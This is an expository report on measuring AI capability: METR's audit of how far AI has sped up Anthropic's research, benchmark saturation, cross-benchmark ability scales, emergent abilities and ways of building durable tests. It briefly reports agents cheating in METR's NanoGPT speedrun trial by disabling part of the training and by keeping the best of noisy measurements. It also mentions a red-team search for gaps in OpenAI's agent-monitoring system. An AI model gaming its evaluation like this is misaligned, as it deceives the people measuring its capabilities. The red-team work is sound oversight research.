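The figure depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', so the comparison would hide some of the speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Rodriguez cites, also gets 1.4, by treating the jump to Mythos as a one-off gain from an unusually large training run.

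METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

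People at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting humans. It couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR had warned about this situation in May. A model can fail a test of whether it can replace a researcher while the company's research goes about twice as fast, so the first premise was false for the form of the capability that arrived first.

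### Twelve times, eight times or twice as fast?

Staff reported much larger gains than the index implies. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These ratings came from informal polls and interviews. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

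These figures could all be compatible. If AI makes 55% of the steps in a project 12 times as fast and leaves the others unchanged, the project goes only about twice as fast. An engineer may be right about the speed of coding and still wait as long as before for an experiment to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had considered an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and found it very unlikely that staff had become four times as fast at everything. So surveys can show that people find a model much more useful than the last one, but the multipliers people report are poor evidence about whether a company has crossed a threshold of two.

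The other measurements are not precise enough for that threshold either. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below two. That may have been Anthropic's best guess, but it had not ruled out a higher figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the report's private version. Anthropic also wrote in that version that a true factor above two seemed plausible. If we treat METR's later estimate of 1.9 and its interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 40%.

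METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November study, accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

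### What readers can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks such as a shortage of data or computing power. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but its view had changed several times as it learned more.

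Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

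Unlike public benchmarks, outside audits can cover unreleased models and how a company uses them. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it relied on Anthropic's cooperation throughout. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data, and midway through the audit it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Bot Mutiny also notes METR's disclosures that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

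The redactions also meant that Ord could examine only the benchmark index, so his criticism concerns that. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion. If so, METR had found better evidence than benchmarks, but readers cannot check it and must either argue about benchmarks or take METR's word.

### Will today's benchmarks still reassure anyone in mid-2027?

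One forecast from early 2026 is that, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models by mid-2027. The forecast is based on how quickly models now saturate tests, including the tasks behind METR's time horizon. Longer tasks would again let evaluators estimate an upper limit on what models can do, but having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars, and new models may pass the tasks soon after the tasks are ready.

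Events since then mostly support the forecast. Models reached near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of its launch. But some tests from 2026 remain hard. In November, the best model succeeded in 18.5% of its attempts at the long programming projects in Zeng and colleagues' test.

But a low average success rate doesn't rule out harm if a single success could cause it. An agent with an independent 18.5% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that an upper limit on an agent's ability depends on its best performance, whereas benchmarks usually report its average.

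The forecast seems most likely to hold for AI research, where Anthropic had already stopped relying on fixed tests in February. It is less certain for biology, because a person still has to do the physical work and a large uplift trial might find that the model gives little help. The forecast also applies only to frontier models, because a small model that fails an old test may still be too weak to be dangerous.

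If a model has a dangerous capability, an accurate test would detect it, so better tests can't help a developer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that capability. The developer would instead need to show that its security and monitoring can contain the model. Anthropic has partly moved to this kind of argument. It promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what the model can do.

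Evaluators can test safeguards too. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee looked for ways around the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

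## Can today's scores predict the next form of a capability?

People often have to decide whether to trust a model with a new kind of work before anyone has built a good test of it. They have only the model's scores on older tests, and there is a respectable argument for using them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, a single ability that contributes to performance on all of them. Language models' scores show the same pattern. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study of 591 models whose scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73. If a general factor causes this pattern, it should also affect success on untested tasks. An older benchmark that still separates the models would then help predict that success.

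The pattern may have another cause. A new model usually comes with more computing power, more data and practice on many kinds of task, so its scores can rise together even if the abilities behind them have little in common. Zhu notes that strong correlations fit both explanations equally well. But if there is a general factor, models that are better at old tasks should also be better at a new form from the start, whereas if developers are improving many separate abilities at once, a strong model may do badly at the new form until its developer works on it.

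### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. They use it to compare models that never took the same test. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This is the testers' formula for a single question, applied to a whole benchmark.

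Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α be 1 for both tests and let the easy test have a difficulty of 0. The scores in brackets are predictions.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | (5%) | 0 |
| Linking model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New model | (98%) | 73% | 4 |

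The linking model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3, one unit above the model's capability. The new model scores 73% on the hard test, so its capability is 4. The formula then gives the missing scores.

This estimate depends heavily on the linking model. If the hard test is about coding and the linking model is unusually good at coding, it might score 50% instead of 27%. The hard test would then seem to have a difficulty of 2, and the new model's estimated capability would fall from 4 to 3 even though its own score was the same. Using many linking models reduces such errors but doesn't remove a bias that the models share. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation of this kind. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

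They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65, and the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers.

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and tested it on the rest. Their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for a single benchmark was 62%. SWE-bench Verified consists of software tasks, like METR's, but its predictions were worse than assigning every model the average would have been. The single benchmarks were at a disadvantage because fewer models were available to fit their lines. Even so, a broad mixture of tests seems to be a safer guide than one test that resembles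 the work.

This is encouraging evidence for a general factor, but it doesn't show that older forms predict newer ones. The 38 benchmarks already included several tests of agents, such as Terminal-Bench. The researchers also randomly chose which models to test the predictions on, so later models could help predict earlier ones.

The formula also can't predict scores on a new form before anyone has run the test, because it needs values of D and α for each benchmark, and these come from scores on that benchmark. Until then, the index can at most predict the order of the models. The estimates of D and α are still poor soon after launch, when nearly every model fails. A model that scores 1% is 4.6 units below the test's difficulty if α is 1, but only 1.5 units below if α is 3. At 0.55 units a year, a score of 50% would be about eight years away in the first case and less than three in the second.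 Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1% to above 60% in about six months.

### Predicting agents from short questions

An earlier project tried to predict a newer form directly from older ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and short programs. They computed principal components, which are weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of this variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

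They related these components to the scores of a similar set of models, trained to follow instructions, on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. They fitted the relation to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the strongest. The predictions for GPT-4 were accurate, although every model used in the fit had scored more than ten percentage points below it. HumanEval, the early test of single functions, had a large weight in the predictions for both collections, so a test of an older form of coding still helped predict how models performed as agents.

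But the researchers held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, so the result rests on three predictions. GPT-4 was also well ahead of most other models at the time, and almost any sensible index would have put it near the top. The agents used simple software, and their tasks were very unlike the projects that today's agents spend days on.

Ruan and colleagues also published prediction formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well on arithmetic, word unscrambling and questions in Persian. This is good evidence that they hadn't just tailored the formulas to the original models. It is weaker evidence that scores can predict a capability's next form, because they could fit the formulas to older models' results on the same tasks.

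### A structural test and a predictive test

Zhu's study is a more recent check that covers far more models and includes benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. It uses a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard saved on July 6, 2026. Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic. In GDPval, judges compare outputs on professional tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests work on a command line, and two benchmarks from the τ-Bench family test agents that use tools while serving a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. After exclusions, the data had 421 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu wrote down the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

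The structural test was a factor analysis to check whether the economic benchmarks share something that the others lack. Factor analysis looks for groups of scores that vary together and gives each pattern an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation it accounts for. With twelve benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. The largest was 9.53 and the next was 0.91, less than the variation in a single benchmark. Random numbers in a table of the same size can easily produce a second eigenvalue of 1.57, so the rule Zhu had chosen kept one factor. It also kept one after the scores were adjusted for the models' release dates. By this test, the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate capability.

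In an exploratory analysis, Zhu also extracted three factors, and all four economic benchmarks belonged mainly to the same one. A knowledge quiz did too, more strongly than two of the four, so calling this factor "the ability to do paid work" is hard to justify.

The predictive test hides one benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation on the economic benchmarks, and using three factors instead raised this to 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The mean squared error fell by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. So the benchmarks contain some information that a single average leaves out.

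The tests disagree because they set different standards. The structural test requires a second factor to account for more variation than random data of the same size would produce, which is hard to do with 96 rows. The predictive test only requires the extra factors to make predictions slightly but consistently better, so a weak second factor can easily pass it and still fail the structural test.

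The predictive result also depends on the method. The three factors improved predictions with two linear methods, which fitted best, but worsened them with two methods based on decision trees. With the linear methods, the average gain was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks than for the economic ones. The data therefore suggest that models differ in more than one way, but they do not show that paid work is what sets them apart.

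For someone choosing an agent, the 77% figure is probably too optimistic. When Zhu predicted GDPval, the other eleven benchmarks included Terminal-Bench and the two τ-Bench tests, which are also recent tests of agents. Hiding those three along with GDPval would show how well the older kinds of test predict the newer kind. Zhu calls this the sharper test but did not run it.

### Why the best models are harder to rank

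A high correlation across all models can coexist with a low one among the best. Suppose scores on two tests depend on a general ability, plus something specific to each test. If the general ability has variance V among the models compared, and the specific part of each test has variance U, the correlation between the tests is

r = V / (V + U)

If the models range from very weak to very strong, V might be 9 and U might be 1, which gives a correlation of 0.9. If scores are normally distributed, the better of two randomly chosen models on one test will also be better on the other 86% of the time. Frontier models are closer together in general ability. If V is only 0.25 among them and U is still 1, the correlation drops to 0.2, and the tests agree about which of two models is better only 56% of the time. A buyer who uses one test to predict the other would then do only slightly better than chance,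 even though the tests haven't changed.

The leading models are close together. The top ten on Ho and colleagues' scale were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Buyers usually choose among models like these, rather than between the newest model and one from 2023.

Some evidence suggests that correlations fall when the comparison is fairer. For example, the rankings on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were less similar for the leading entries than for all entries. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimated fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. Zhu also cites *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, where adjusting for model size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to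 0.48. Neither adjustment is the same as looking only at frontier models, because a small, cheap model and a large one can come out on the same day.

A weak correlation among the leaders doesn't prove that the tests measure different abilities, either. U includes luck, which matters more when the real differences between models are small. Suppose each test correlates only 0.5 with a repeat of itself among the frontier models. A correlation of 0.2 between two such tests would then correspond to 0.4 between the abilities they measure, because the usual correction divides by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5. Evaluators need repeated runs to make this correction. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an old test predicts the leaders' ranking on new work poorly because the work requires different abilities or because the scores are noisy.

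### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An index is easiest to use if success on a new form rises steadily with general ability. On some tasks, however, several models in a row scored no better than chance before a larger one suddenly did well. Researchers call such abilities emergent. They are a serious problem for anyone who relies on today's scores, because no one can tell from a chance-level score when it will rise.

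In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score answers, and that the models improve smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
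|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that improves from 50% to 70% per digit has learned a lot, but on a test of 30 questions it will probably go from no correct answers to one at most. The next improvement of the same size, from 70% to 90%, raises the score by 32 points. Scoring each digit separately would have shown steady progress. The same applies to agent tests in which a nearly complete project counts as a failure.

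Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, accept only part of this argument. They still found jumps on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they used the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. They also point out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. For example, a payment goes to the wrong place even if nine of the account number's ten digits are correct.

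Having too few models can also make a steep curve look like a jump. If five models cover a huge range of sizes, one may be at the bottom of the curve and the next near the top, with nothing in between. Ruan and colleagues used many more models on four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, and found smooth S-shaped curves. They could often predict where scores would take off, provided the weaker models did at least slightly better than chance.

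### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues wanted to forecast an ability even when current models show no trace of it. They fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to succeed at the task earlier in general training than an ordinary model does, and more examples move this point earlier still. If we know how the point moves as the number of examples shrinks, we can estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

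They measured a model's general strength by its pretraining loss L, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better. Success on a task follows

P = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

so it stays at a floor B until the loss falls below a threshold E, and then rises at a rate A. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, N:

E = k(log N)<sup>a</sup> + c

The researchers took versions of a small model from different points in its training and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. They used the results to estimate k, a and c. To predict the threshold for an ordinary model, they set N to the small number of examples in its prompt.

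They tried this on four tests where larger models had already succeeded, so they knew the right answer. They fitted the curves to an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and checked the predictions against the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predicted thresholds were within their target of 0.1 units of loss. They then removed the strongest versions of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict success at 4.3 times the training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

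If the compute used for the largest training runs doubles every nine months, a figure cited in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), a factor of 1.9 gives about eight months of warning and a factor of 4.3 gives about 19. The real warning would be shorter, because better training methods also improve models. For tasks on which small models already have some success, OpenAI had made predictions a thousandfold ahead in compute.

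Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved almost no problems. They predicted that a version would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest version had 70 billion, so they couldn't check the forecast.

To use the method to predict a capability's next form, someone must already know what the new task will be and have examples of it, often several hundred. That is feasible for school mathematics but much harder for software projects that take weeks. Such projects also require combining many skills, and the researchers caution that fine-tuning may work less well on such tasks.

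Changes in training since 2024 also make prediction harder. Ho and colleagues report that every model that advanced the frontier on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Developers produce these models largely through further training after pretraining, so two models with the same pretraining loss can now have very different abilities. Snell and colleagues had warned that their predictions might not hold for models trained in other ways.

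On the combined scale, progress appears to speed up when these models arrive. Ho and colleagues estimate that it rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. But an average over many benchmarks can hide a jump on one of them, and their method for detecting changes in speed isn't reliable. In simulations where the speed stayed constant, it falsely detected a change 38% of the time on average.

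### Predicting results that are already known

Back-testing checks more directly whether an old proxy can predict later results. A researcher chooses a past date, makes a prediction using only what had come out by then, and compares it with what happened. The prediction should also beat a simple alternative, such as extending the trend in scores. Nearly all scores rise over time, so a proxy can look impressive even if it predicts only that newer models will do better.

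Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of the best models. Two predicted scores directly, one from release dates and the other from training compute. The other four used the date or the compute to predict a general measure of ability, and then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either the first principal component of benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

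The researchers sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They used the first group to predict the second, the first two to predict the third, and the first three to predict the last. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Route to the prediction | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
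|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting scores through the general factor gave about a third less error than the simple date trend. This supports using an index, although a poorly chosen way of using one did worse than no index. The data are thin, because few models were at the frontier and some prediction periods lasted only two months. All six benchmarks also kept the same form throughout, and none tested agents.

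Pimpale and colleagues also tested a case closer to a buyer's problem, in which the new model has already taken some tests. They predicted its score on one benchmark from its scores on the others with an error of 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 when they used only its release date. Zhu's data show a similar advantage on the economic benchmarks, where the average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and information about release timing and scale explained 46%. However, Zhu split the models at random, so this did not test predicting later models from earlier ones.

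After the back-test, Pimpale and colleagues used Elo ratings to forecast agents' future scores. In early 2025 they predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 and reach 90% around March. The record was still 80.9% when OpenAI gave up the benchmark in February 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. That is quite accurate for a forecast made a year ahead. But by then leaked answers and faulty tasks had made the score a doubtful measure of programming ability, so predicting it accurately does not show that the method can predict that ability. The same is true of a successful back-test against a flawed benchmark.

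Old scores can also mislead when the form of a task stays the same. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, tested 19 open models on 12 sets of questions with known dates, in areas such as medicine, law and patents. A model's accuracy on the latest year's questions predicted its accuracy on the next year's with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, predictions from year-old results had more than twice the error of predictions from the previous month's results. A proxy for a new form should therefore have to predict better than a recent score on similar tasks, where one exists, and not just better than an old average.

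Changes in how developers build models are harder to foresee. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend on their scale from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models arrived just then. They had chosen that date deliberately as a hard test, so the small error is some evidence that the trend is reliable. But the trend concerns general capability, so it could be accurate on average and still be far off for one new kind of work.

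These studies predict results for later models or on later questions, or fill in missing scores. To test whether proxies carry over to a successor form, a study would have to predict results on a benchmark that didn't exist at the cut-off date. It should compare models released at about the same time, so that the trend over time can't account for most of the accuracy, and count the cases where choosing by the old scores would give the wrong model. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that AI forecasting has few resolved predictions to learn from and recommend systematically comparing influential models' predictions with outcomes.

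Part of the data needed for such a test already exists. Zhu published the July 2026 leaderboard data in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed. A researcher could use this data to predict how the models on the leaderboard will rank on a benchmark released afterwards, publish the prediction, and then run the models on that benchmark.

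## How can a test be built to keep measuring later forms?

Old scores give only a rough idea of how models will do at a new form, so it helps to have a test of that form ready when people start to rely on it. Evaluators have tried several ways to make tests last longer. These methods differ in cost and in whether they address a ceiling, a missing demand, a shortcut or an obstacle.

### Start from what the capability requires

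In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) proposes starting test design with the capability, whereas benchmark makers often start with tasks that are easy to collect and grade. The evaluator first states the capability that a developer claims, then identifies the theory behind the claim, and then works out what a system and its surroundings would need if that theory is right. Finally, the evaluator checks whether the planned test can distinguish a system that meets those needs from one that gets the same score in a simpler way.

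Kalaitzidis tried the procedure on a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI that learns from its own experience, without engineers to manage its training. The proposal draws partly on cybernetics, which treats learning as correcting errors through feedback from the environment. Dupoux and colleagues wanted to count the trials a system needs to learn a new task and compare the number with people's. But a system that had trained on many similar tasks might also need few trials, even if it learned nothing from feedback. Kalaitzidis suggests interrupting the feedback during the test. Performance should then drop if the system learns from feedback and stay about the same if it relies on earlier training.

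An evaluator could do the same with a coding agent. If people believe the agent improves its programs by reading test results, the evaluator can withhold those results in half the runs and see whether the agent's programs get worse.

The procedure mainly addresses missing demands and shortcuts, and it requires little more than careful thought. But the evidence for it is limited. Kalaitzidis audited one proposal on paper, without running any models. Kalaitzidis says people should reject the procedure if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions just as well, but that comparison has not been done yet. Kalaitzidis also treats disagreement between people who apply the procedure as a finding rather than a defect, which makes it hard to tell whether the procedure is reliable.

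How a system gets its results matters most to a buyer when the work changes form, which is also when old scores are least reliable. A system that relied on familiar tasks is then more likely to fail than one that can learn from feedback. While the work stays the same, a buyer can reasonably ignore the difference.

### Keep only the questions that models fail

A more common method is to write hard questions, try them on the best current models and discard any that the models can answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applies this method on a large scale. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that models would fail. About 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve them, and the organisers published 2,500.

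When the exam came out in January 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record reached 48.4% by mid-February 2026, while human experts score about 90% in their own fields. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. So the test still had room for higher scores a year and a half after launch, longer than ARC-AGI-3 lasted.

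Some of that room may consist of faulty questions, because models are almost certain to fail a question whose answer key is wrong. The filter passed roughly 19% of attempts. If 3% of the submitted questions had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers would then have to catch these errors in fields where few people can check an answer.

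The filter can also select for the quirks of one generation of models. Suppose 280 questions survive it, 100 because they require unusually deep reasoning and 180 because current models misread a certain kind of diagram. If developers fix the diagram problem, the score will rise from near zero to about 64% with no improvement in reasoning. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch were partly by design, and warn that small rises from near zero are not strong evidence of progress. An evaluator could check for quirks by keeping a random sample of unfiltered questions that experts consider equally hard. If scores rise much faster on the filtered questions than on this sample, the filter probably selected for quirks.

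The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, or $200 for each published question, not counting the time of reviewers and contributors who won nothing. The resulting test has a higher ceiling than earlier ones but takes the same form. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score would not show that a model can do research on its own.

### Renew the questions, or ask about the future

Filtering can also be repeated as models improve. In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) described a platform where people wrote examples to fool a current language model and other people checked that the examples were fair. Developers could train a better model on these examples, and people would then try to fool that one. New examples reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answers, and each round can be harder than the last.

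Scores from different rounds of Dynabench aren't directly comparable. A model that gets 60% on the third round may be better than one that got 80% on the first. To compare the scores, an evaluator has to run some of the same models on both rounds. The examples also kept the same form, a short text with a short answer, so the new questions didn't test what an agent does over several hours.

Forecasting contests protect against leaked answers better than private test sets do, because the answers don't exist yet when the models respond. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has run contests between professional forecasters and bots, and the professionals led in the early rounds.

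Repeated contests of this kind can show whether the bots are catching up. They would also keep working if the bots pulled ahead, because forecasts are scored against what actually happens. But they need many questions. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. A common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The first forecaster's average error is 0.21 and the second's is 0.22. It would take about 340 such questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

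Even a perfect forecaster can't score below 0.21 on these questions, so forecasting tests also have a best possible score, though nobody knows exactly what it is. The organisers also have to wait months for the answers, and by then developers may have replaced the models.

### Measure progress in dollars

An optimisation problem, such as making a program faster, has no answer key and no obvious top score. METR (2026) used this kind of problem for its expenditure horizon. METR draws one curve showing how much improvement people achieve with a given budget, and another for an agent. Agents tend to do better at small budgets and people at large ones. The horizon is the budget at which the curves cross.

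METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Estimates from two of the most active contributors implied that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then had AI agents try to beat a record set in March 2026, starting from that record and with budgets of around $10,000 each.

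The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but they had kept the best of many noisy measurements, and their gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the contributions were good enough to accept in principle. Some agents also cheated, for instance by switching off part of the training just before the finish.

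The dollar figure depends heavily on what human work costs. Suppose an agent quickly finds a 1.5% improvement and then nothing more. If people need $2,500 for each 1%, the agent's horizon is $3,750. If they need $5,000, the same result gives a horizon of $7,500. METR points out that errors in the estimated cost of human work have less effect on the size of the improvement and the ranking of the models. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for comparing models.

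The scale has no fixed upper limit, but it can stop working. If an agent's returns no longer diminish faster than people's, the curves never cross and the agent has no expenditure horizon. METR expects this to happen at some point and would then report what an agent spends on each 1% improvement, as it already does for people. Few benchmark makers have such a plan for what to measure next.

The method needs a problem with a single clear goal and results that are easy to check, which rules out much of AI research. If the starting point is too recent, other agents may already have found the easy improvements, and if it is too old, the model may have learned later improvements in training. METR doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on NanoGPT. Because the agents worked alone, the results don't show how much they would help a human researcher.

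### Test one skill and hold the rest fixed

A research project requires good experiments and working code, so a score for the whole project can't show which has improved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two. The tested model reads a research problem and describes in words which experiments to run. Claude Opus 4.8 writes and runs the code for every tested model and reports the results. The tested model then chooses the next experiment, and this repeats until the model has used 40 hours on a single H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

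The eight tasks cover subjects such as preparing training data and making models resist harmful prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn designed them so that the best possible score is far above what experts achieve. Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. The main result is a compute multiplier:

M = C<sub>expert</sub> / C<sub>model</sub>

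Each C is the chip time needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, M is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn compared only final scores, not how quickly models reached them, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months.

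These results can both be true because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that scores 11% higher at every point reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, twice as fast as the expert, but its final score of 1.11 is only 11% higher. Even with a scale that has no ceiling, the evaluator must still choose what to count, and that choice can determine whether progress seems to be accelerating.

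If Jaffe and Sherburn had compared every model directly with the experts, the multiplier would have had its own ceiling. Once a model beats the best expert score, its multiplier depends only on how soon it reached that score, so gains beyond it aren't counted. They therefore compared each model with whichever of GPT-4, Opus 5.0 and the experts was closest in release date, dating the experts to the release of Opus 4.8, and then converted the results to a common scale. Evaluators could add newer reference models in the same way. Replacing the model that writes the code would be harder, since it could change everyone's multiplier.

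Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether separating the roles hid some of a model's ability, since a researcher who never sees the code can miss things. When Opus 4.8 did the whole job alone, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it only chose the experiments, so the separation made no detectable difference for this model.

The method also lets an evaluator add one demand at a time. Real research rarely comes with a program that scores each attempt, so for four tasks the researchers withheld the scoring program and the data for checking progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts hadn't worked under the harder conditions. Still, comparing scores with and without these aids is a direct way to estimate how much a model depends on clear feedback.

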